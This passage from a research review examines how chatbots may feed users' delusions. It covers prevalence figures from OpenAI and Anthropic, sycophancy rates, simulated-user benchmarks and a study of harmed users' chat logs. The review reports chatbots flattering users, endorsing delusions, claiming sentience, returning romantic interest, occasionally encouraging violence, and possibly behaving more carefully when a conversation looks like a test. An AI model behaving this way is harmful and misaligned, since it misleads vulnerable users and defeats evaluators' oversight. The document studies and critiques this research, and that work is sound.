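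- the written definition of "possible signs", including its treatment of fiction, jokes and questions about a relative;
- whether the classifier read single messages, whole conversations or a user's entire week;
- the size and dates of the sample, how OpenAI drew it and which languages it covered;
- how often the classifier agreed with clinicians, in each language;
- the margin of error.

OpenAI warned that its tools change over time and that later measurements may not be comparable with these. If it published a second figure, it would also have to run the new classifier on the old sample to show a trend.

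### How much the replies improved

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65% to 80% compared with the 15 August version. It gave no starting rate, so readers can't calculate how common these replies were after the update. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found smaller gains. They judged 39% to 52% fewer replies undesirable than with GPT-4o, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the August version of GPT-5, so one would expect the improvement over GPT-4o to be larger. The choice of conversations or the graders may explain why it was smaller.

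Automated tests showed the largest improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that scores rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. But OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was almost certain to score poorly. A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different cases, would also have scored higher. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, the error rate fell by a little under half. GPT-5 is probably safer than GPT-4o, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts agree, but an ordinary user would notice a much smaller improvement than the rise in the mental health score suggests.

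OpenAI's later updates have focused more on safeguards than on prevalence. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress. In May, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, again using deliberately hard cases and without publishing the underlying rates.

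OpenAI has the means to publish more. It released figures on the kinds of messages people in 126 countries sent in the second quarter of 2026. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to search real user conversations for users whose mood gets worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT coached a user who wanted to make a girl cry. Sheahan published examples and comparisons between models, but no rate of harm.

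### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT and Claude

Phang and colleagues ran their study of ChatGPT alongside a randomised trial. They searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, using automated annotators (language models that label messages according to written codes). They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day.

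Most of the roughly 6,000 power users the researchers examined in detail rarely or never showed most of the signs. In the top tenth, a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would have hidden. Because OpenAI could link chats to accounts, the researchers could also track changes over three months. Most users changed little or showed fewer signs, and a small group showed more. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused these changes.

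Developers can match users' chats with their survey answers, which outsiders can do only with logs from volunteers. OpenAI received 4,076 replies to a survey in ChatGPT, and its team could analyse the chats of about 400 respondents. Automated annotators found more emotional signs in the chats of those who considered ChatGPT a friend. This is some evidence that the annotators detected something real, though respondents chose to take part. The results don't describe ChatGPT use as a whole, because the team analysed only English conversations and most signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. OpenAI has published the annotators' prompts, so other researchers can test them.

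Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning people came with an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic started from 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations, removed those devoted to writing stories and other content, and dropped roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user. The study did not cover delusions or extreme use, so it can't show that either is rare.

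The 2.9% figure is a share of conversations, so it is a poor guide to the share of users who have affective conversations. If every user had 34 conversations and one of them was affective, 2.9% of conversations would be affective, but 100% of users would have had one. The figure is therefore compatible with Pew's finding that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support. It also can't be applied to companion apps, because Anthropic designed Claude for other purposes and trains it to discourage romantic roleplay. Anthropic cautions that usage may be very different on platforms built for companionship.

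Anthropic also found that users' language became slightly more positive during these conversations, and called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". It acknowledged that people may describe their problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. A more serious problem is that this measure can count a delusion as an improvement, since a man who becomes convinced that he is a prophet may be delighted. OpenAI's search for worsening moods would tend to miss him for the same reason.

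### Sycophancy and distorted beliefs on Claude

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic took one conversation with its chatbot from each of about 639,000 users. In roughly 6% of these conversations, users asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those guidance conversations, but in 25% of the ones about relationships and 38% of the ones about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

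Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, and reports that it was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on that topic. The test used real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which favours a new model, as OpenAI's tests did. But the test was also made harder, because the new model had to continue each conversation as if it had written the earlier sycophantic replies. A Claude model graded the responses and humans checked a small subset, so a blind spot that the models share could go unnoticed.

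Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions, come closest to measuring chatbot-associated delusions. They studied "disempowerment", which covers false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't the user's own and actions that go against the user's values. Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The results included:

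- severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300;
- signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations in the sample;
- signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018%;
- severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300.

In some of the severe cases, Claude answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they had come to believe, and most expressed no regret.

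The similarity between this 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. Their severe category also includes fabricated information, so a conversation could fall into it without involving any delusion.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall without anyone being safer. For the same reason, it is risky to apply Claude's rates to another chatbot. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential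 for distorted beliefs, but they also expect rates to differ substantially between developers.

Sharma and colleagues report, as their main evidence of accuracy, that more than 95% of the automated ratings came within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. This standard is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one step only on the severe ones, which matter most. They think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people may not return to the same chat to report a regret. That is plausible, but false positives could make the rates too high, and the team warns against treating them as precise. It has published its prompts and categories, so outsiders can at least apply the same test to other chat logs.

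To study a longer period, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before the rise, but the mix of people who left ratings may also have changed, and the team could not separate the two explanations.

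Users were more likely than average to approve of conversations that could disempower them, and of those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave low ratings mainly where they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The team then tested one of the models that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude. Selecting the replies this model favoured did not much change how common disempowering answers were. On those prompts, Anthropic's training signal did not reward disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

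## Testing chatbots with simulated users

Outside researchers can test chatbots much as Anthropic did with its invented prompts, because the method requires no user data. They create a simulated user, a script or language model that plays a person, and score the chatbot's replies. No vulnerable person has to take part, and researchers can test every chatbot in the same situations.

Such a test measures a disposition: how readily a chatbot replies badly in situations that the researchers chose. The number of people hurt depends on two other quantities as well:

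people harmed = people who have such conversations × chance of a bad reply × chance that a bad reply does harm

Simulated users help measure only how a chatbot behaves in conversation. A chatbot that endorses delusions in 40% of test conversations may harm many people or very few, depending on who talks to it and what they would have believed anyway.

### How researchers build a test

1. **Write the persona.** Researchers decide what the user believes, what condition the user has and what the user wants from the chatbot. Psychiatrists often write or check this description.
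2. **Choose the length.** The cheapest test sends a single message. A longer one follows a fixed script, or has a language model improvise the user's side. Researchers can also paste in an existing conversation and ask the chatbot only for the next reply.
3. **Run the chatbot.** Most teams use the developer interface, or API, through which a program can send thousands of messages. Replies vary by chance, so a careful team sends each message several times.
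4. **Score the replies.** Human raters or an automated annotator apply written criteria, such as whether the reply accepts a delusion as true or suggests seeking help.
5. **Check the scorer.** Clinicians rate a sample of the same replies, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

Clinicians sometimes play the user themselves. Clarke (2025) reports in *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* that psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK tested the free version of ChatGPT this way. Human testers can improvise, but their conversations are slow to produce and hard to repeat exactly.

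### Single messages and short scripts

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen et al., 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send and matched them with 79 ordinary ones. In late August 2025, they typed all 158 into each version in the public web app. Blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

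The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones with the free version of ChatGPT, 14 times as high with GPT-4o, and 9 times as high with GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users. The Washington Times (2026) reported the psychiatrists' concern that the free version's poor result matters most for economically disadvantaged users, who are at greater risk of psychosis.

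Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) described the GPT-5 result as "nine times the rate", but the result was nine times the odds. If 5% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, the odds would be 5 to 95. Nine times those odds is 45 to 95, which means 32% of replies would be poor, about six times the rate. Odds 43 times as high would mean 69%, about 14 times the rate. The ratios are also imprecise, because ordinary messages rarely get a poor reply. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the free version ran from 18 to 113.

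Testing whether a chatbot gives way as a conversation goes on requires more than a single message. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) built an early benchmark for this, with 16 scripted conversations of 12 user messages each. A clinician wrote the scripts, in which a lonely or curious user develops a delusion and finally proposes to act on it. In eight scripts the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly, while in the other eight the user disguises them as ordinary requests, much as someone who has just lost a job might ask about tall bridges.

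The team tested eight models and used GPT-4o-mini to score their replies for confirming the delusion (0 to 2), enabling harm (0 to 2) and suggesting help (yes or no, at six points in each conversation).

| Model | Confirms delusion | Enables harm | Suggestions of help, out of 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
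| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

All the models did worse, on average, when the scripts disguised the danger. In 40% of the conversations, the chatbot never suggested help.

Au Yeung and colleagues interpret the overall confirmation score of 0.91 as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions rather than challenge them. The mean and the published standard deviation of 0.88 together imply that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, 22% avoided the question and 35% endorsed it. Most replies were therefore not evasive, even though the mean is close to 1, the score for a reply that neither confirms nor denies the delusion. Challenging was the most common response, but it is still alarming that about a third of replies endorsed the delusion.

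### What a long history does to the replies

Many reported delusions developed over hundreds or thousands of messages. A language model generates each reply from as much of the conversation as fits in its context window, the text it can process at once. It tends to continue patterns in that text, so a history full of agreement may lead to more agreement.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using a 116-turn conversation. A researcher had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a real conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team gave the five models none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it, then added a test message. In one test message, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication,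 and in another he wants to cut off his family.

Human raters scored the 195 replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety, without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed well on the replies that several of them rated, but a single person rated 135 of the 195.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
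| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

The gap between the models widened as they were given more of the conversation history. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini's more than doubled. Grok already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. GPT-5.2 became safer, often citing Lee's earlier messages as a reason for concern and apologising for having played along.

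Some of the worst replies contained sensible advice. Given half the history, Gemini urged Lee to stay on his mood stabilisers, but argued that they protected his ability to record "glitches" in the simulation. This reply would have passed a test that checked only whether the chatbot supported the medication.

These findings are based on one invented man with one delusion, and usually on one reply per test message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models, using a loosely controlled script and not making the AI itself an object of the delusion. The first criticism is fair, but the last is harder to accept, because Lee's chatbot claims to be conscious and in one test message he proposes that he and the chatbot are the only conscious minds.

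*DelusionEval* replaces the invented user with 589 excerpts from real chat logs, most of them about 20 messages long. The model being tested replies to each user message, but the next message always comes from the original log, so a good reply can't change what the user says later. GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 behaviours. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, which is only moderate agreement.

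| Replies | Delusional | Relationship-building | Facilitating harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chat logs | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it did far better when the researchers ran it again, largely because they had chosen excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. OpenAI's own tests showed the same selection effect. The original users may also have had a different version of GPT-4o, or memories and instructions that the test left out. The second run is therefore a fairer comparison for new models than the original logs.

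GPT-5.4 still improved greatly on that second run, discouraging violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, against 25.0% in the original logs. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 produced relationship-building replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%), and GPT-4o's replies were more delusional than those of the older GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. OpenAI's newest models did well, though Google's did not stand out. Others can check the scoring using the published code.

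Longer histories also led to worse replies in *DelusionEval*, where adding 350 earlier messages raised the share that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 became more delusional with a longer history, whereas Nicholls and colleagues had found that GPT-5.2 became safer. The two results may be compatible. Lee's first 50 turns gave GPT-5.2 evidence that he was ill, which a single message had not. The *DelusionEval* excerpts already contained such evidence, so further messages may mainly have added pressure to conform. Claude Opus 4.5's results fit this explanation, since its safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 with half of Lee's history and then fell to 2.47 with all of it.

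### An audit with thirty kinds of user

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of users. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 users three times with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

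Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the greatest number of concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder the fewest. Healthy simulated users with the same aims received significantly fewer than the vulnerable ones. Replies usually became more concerning as the conversation went on. When the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies stayed about 0.4 points safer for at least five turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting each reply to an estimate of how delusional the user's language had become substantially weakened the escalation.

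The title's word "validated" calls for caution because clinicians often disagreed about individual exchanges. Twenty-seven clinicians made 488 ratings of these exchanges. The automated scores correlated with their ratings at 0.49, while ratings of the same exchange by two clinicians correlated at only 0.41. The automated scorer was therefore about as good as one more clinician, but a single clinician's rating had a reliability of only 0.31. By the standard formula, it would take the average of about nine clinicians' ratings to reach 0.80. The scorer did better on whole conversations, where its ratings agreed closely with those of one of the study's psychiatrists.

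Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the team retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that bias towards Claude does not explain its lead. That is probably right, but they compared the 1.9 with scores that Claude had given the other chatbots. A clean check would have used GPT-5 to test and judge those chatbots as well.

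Tests by Au Yeung, Nicholls and Weilnhammer and their colleagues, which used three different kinds of scorer, support the ranking. In all three, Claude models came first or joint first, recent OpenAI models were close behind, and Gemini did worse. Grok came last in the two tests that included it. These results apply only to the versions tested. The newest models in *DelusionEval* were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and the developers have since released successors that could do better or worse.

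### The rational-user model

Simulated users can also be purely mathematical. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user is Bayesian, which means she revises her confidence exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants.

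The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In fact it is, but she starts at 50–50. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It usually reports one of them at random. But in a fixed share of rounds, called π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
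4. She updates her belief as though the chatbot were always impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). She needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the falsehood, since 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130. The chatbot is designed only to please her, but her doubts lead it to give her misleading reports, which deepen those doubts.

Suppose that π is 50%. At the start, a report points to the truth 55% of the time, so she is more likely than not to learn it. After two misleading reports, her belief in the truth falls to 31% and the next report has only a 45% chance of pointing to the truth, so she tends to move further from it. The table shows how often she would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood if the conversation had no time limit. Chandra and colleagues stopped their conversations after 100 rounds, which would make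 the figures slightly lower.

| Share of replies chosen to please her (π) | Chance of 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. A chatbot that could only report true evidence misled fewer users, but it still misled some by selecting which evidence to report. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped much more. These users were safest with extremely sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easy to detect.

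#### How far the assumptions hold

The chance of a spiral depends heavily on the user's starting belief. If she begins 88% sure of the truth instead of 50%, the chance at π = 50% falls from 31% to about 0.4%. Few people start out undecided about whether they live in a simulation, but someone with a new theory might well be unsure whether it is true. Chandra and colleagues are right that a different starting belief changes the rates and not the pattern, but the change in rates can make a common outcome rare.

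Their estimate of π also looks high. They cite SycEval for a range of 50% to 70%, but that benchmark also counts cases where a chatbot gives in to a user who is right. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in SycEval, chatbots switched to a wrong answer in about 15% of cases. In the model, a user who is already convinced of a falsehood tends to drift back towards the truth unless π exceeds about 17%.

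The user in the table is rational only in a narrow sense, because she wrongly trusts the chatbot to be impartial. Suppose instead that she knows how the chatbot works but not how sycophantic it is. Ville's inequality, a general result in probability, then implies that she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Sycophancy can still raise her risk, as the simulations show. But the title is easy to misread, because high rates of false confidence require misplaced trust, which real users may well have.

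Other assumptions could raise or lower the risk. The simulated user hears nothing from friends, doctors or newspapers, which makes her easier to mislead than most people, though perhaps not than someone who has withdrawn from everyone else. She is also harder to mislead because she never gets tired, lonely or flattered. The chatbot's sycophancy stays fixed, although the tests with long histories suggest that it can grow. The model shows how a spiral could happen without mental illness, but not how often one does. Researchers can check it against real conversations, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how users and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs in the logs of 19 people.

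### The developer interface and the public app

A developer interface gives access to a model without the rest of the app that the public uses. The app may add hidden instructions, filters, memories of earlier chats and a system that passes sensitive messages to a different model. Au Yeung, Nicholls and Weilnhammer, each with colleagues, used developer interfaces. Shen and colleagues used the app, so they could test the free version as the public uses it.

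*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot responses through the developer interface with those in the ChatGPT app. The language model Kimi K2 simulated users with conspiracy theories, psychotic or manic ideas, or pseudoscientific projects. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half of them through the developer interface. For the other half, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. For the developer interface, the team chose two versions that OpenAI describes as matching the models in the app.

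Through the developer interface, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as in the app, and it referred users to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two settings, and it behaved somewhat worse in the app. Because the direction of the difference varied by model, researchers can't apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface. GPT-4o behaved worse than GPT-5 in both settings, and in the app it showed about three times as much bad behaviour.

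The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each model in each setting, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Even in the app test, ChatGPT had none of the memories it may build up over months with a regular user, because the team used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

### Unrealistic users and recognisable tests

The clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit found the simulated conversations convincing and called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. However, the simulated users may not have been typical, because the language model playing them was instructed to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it had succeeded. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how a chatbot treats the average person with depression.

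Tests with simulated users can miss problems that arise with real people. In medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Tests with simulated patients had not predicted this failure. Real people may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand the answer. A person with delusions may likewise ignore a good reply, and scoring the chatbot's text would not reveal this.

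The format of a test can also affect its results. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's health product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test forced the chatbot to choose from four options and prevented it from asking questions, restrictions that no ordinary user would impose.

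Most simulated conversations are also far too short. Ten or twenty turns may be enough to catch a chatbot that gives in quickly, but the results with longer histories suggest a chatbot can pass a short test and do worse hundreds of messages later. Longer tests cost more, and the simulated user may stop making sense. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing to ChatGPT, which kept responding supportively.

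A chatbot may also behave differently, probably more carefully, if it treats the conversation as a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but a model can pick up on cues without mentioning them. *DelusionEval* may contain such cues, because its anonymisation software replaced casual names with full names and sometimes professional titles. A chatbot would probably be less careful if it thought the user was writing fiction. Grok's written reasoning sometimes noted that Lee appeared to be role-playing, and the model then joined in without checking. Researchers often can't tell whether a chatbot has taken a message for a test or for fiction.

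### Results that go out of date

Clinical journals publish slowly compared with how often AI companies release new models. *JAMA Psychiatry* published Shen and colleagues' results in March 2026, seven months after the test, and by then OpenAI had released at least two new versions of ChatGPT. Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit came out in August 2026, when GPT-5 was a year old and OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. Such results don't show which chatbot is safe today, but they remain useful as a historical record, especially for lawsuits about harm that happened while those models were in use.

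A model can also change while keeping its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August run of the same prompts through the same developer interface. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but good outweighed bad by a similar margin in October. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two runs, so the shift more likely came from a change in GPT-5 than from a change in the test.

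To keep results current, testers can rerun their tests whenever a model changes, and several teams have published their code so that others can too. But a developer can train a model on published test messages, deliberately or not, and the model may then do well on them without responding any better to real users. Training on the test is harder when the simulated users improvise, because no two conversations are the same. Testers could also keep some of their personas secret, but that would make their results harder for others to check.

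## Studying the transcripts and reports of people who were harmed

Chat logs from people who came to harm show what they typed and how the chatbot replied over weeks or months, whereas a test with a simulated user depends on someone's guess about what a person with delusions would type. To get these logs, researchers first have to find the people, and in most of the main studies they found many of them through the same organisation.

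### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, then 25, founded the Human Line Project, a Canadian advocacy organisation, in the summer of 2025, according to Futurism. In January 2026 its support group had around 200 members, according to the public radio station WAER (2026). Some were recovering from their own delusional episodes, and others were friends or relatives of people who had had one. The organisation also connects people with lawyers and mental health professionals, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Brisson told Harrison Dupré (2026) that it had received 350 cases by March (*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

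In their paper, Moore and colleagues thank Brisson and Allan Brooks, one of the group's moderators, for connecting them with participants. Brooks is suing OpenAI, according to another public radio station, WCBU (2026). People who sue have a reason to blame the chatbot. This makes logs more valuable than recollections, because the conversations usually took place before anyone thought of suing. Participants can still choose which conversations to hand over. Eight of the 19 people in the Stanford-led study supplied PDF or Word files, and five of those eight supplied only one conversation.

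Members of a support group also hear one another's stories and may start to describe their own in the same terms. This could affect their answers to a survey, but not what they typed to a chatbot months earlier.

The main studies overlap, too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* and *DelusionEval* reuse the logs from the Stanford-led study, and some of the same people may appear in the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues coded. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between studies of separate groups of people.

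### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a survey, the Human Line Project and contacts in the media. On its website, SPIRALS, the team begins its call for participants by asking visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. Only four of the 19 participants, three men and one woman aged between 30 and 55, gave their age and gender.

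Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. Six participants developed rituals, such as a special greeting to check that "their" chatbot was still the same one. One participant relied on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe in an invention for seeing into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters and developed romantic feelings for it. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

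The logs range in size from 125 messages to 121,415, which is 31% of the total. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. A simple count would mostly describe a few heavy users, so Moore and colleagues mostly report the average across participants, which gives each person equal weight. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 22% of all the messages they sent, but the average across participants was only 9%.

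#### How the team labelled the messages

The team wrote 28 codes, each defining one behaviour with examples of what does and doesn't count. An automated annotator read each message, with earlier messages for context, and scored it from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to the speaker. A message counted as showing a behaviour if its score reached that code's cut-off, which was either 7 or 9.

| Behaviour | Share of that speaker's messages |
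|---|---:|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% |

Chatbots showed at least one kind of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. Much of this was affirmation, which may be justified. Telling users that their ideas are hugely significant is more worrying. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

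To check the annotator, the team took ten messages it had flagged for each code and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three of the paper's authors rated each message without seeing the annotator's answer. The annotator agreed with the human majority almost as well as the humans agreed with one another. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.566 for the annotator and 0.613 among the humans.

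But the annotator also flagged too many messages. Among the 280 random ones, it found the behaviour in question 49 times, while the human majority found only 25 cases. Most of the shares in the table are probably too high, though the error differs between codes. The team reports that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. That figure is especially doubtful because it includes messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, and the human majority confirmed only five of the 14 messages the annotator flagged for this.

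#### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message that the annotator had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way. The percentages overlap because a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling and also discourage the act.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
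|---|---:|---:|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbot encouraged violence after 33.3% of violent messages, according to the paper's chart and the authors' summary. One passage in the paper gives the figure as 17%, probably by mistake, since that matches the share of violent messages after which the chatbot discouraged violence.

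These percentages are uncertain. The two researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but only the annotator labelled the replies. In the validation sample, the human majority confirmed only three of the ten messages that the annotator had flagged as facilitating violence, and three of the ten it had flagged as discouraging violence. The annotator was probably more accurate on replies to openly violent messages, where either response is more likely, but the true percentages could still be much lower.

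The percentages may also depend heavily on a few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. Moore described these exchanges to Harrison Dupré as "edge cases". They are enough to show that chatbots sometimes encouraged violence, but not to estimate how often chatbots would encourage other violent users.

#### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

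All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. The paper gives the number who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another. Fifteen did so in at least five messages, which may explain the difference.

Chatbots often returned users' romantic interest. According to the authors' summary, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user did. This must be a ratio of odds, because the chance in any three messages was already about 25% to 30%, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the chance to between 70% and 80%, or nearly three times what it was.

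The team then tested whether conversations went on longer after certain kinds of message. They counted how many messages followed each one in the same conversation, and compared messages that showed a given behaviour with messages at the same relative position that did not. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient.

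The analysis can't show that claims of sentience and intimacy increased user engagement, although Harrison Dupré wrote that they doubled it. For example, one participant might flirt with the chatbot throughout conversations of 400 messages, while another discusses physics with it in conversations of 100 messages and never flirts. At the same relative position in a conversation, a flirtatious message would have four times as many messages after it as a message about physics, even if flirting never prolonged a conversation. The team allowed for similarity among messages from the same person when it calculated its margins of error, but this does not remove differences between people.

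A stricter analysis would compare each participant's romantic conversations with their other conversations. Even then, a user who felt lonely one evening might both flirt more and stay longer. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies how affectionate the chatbot is.

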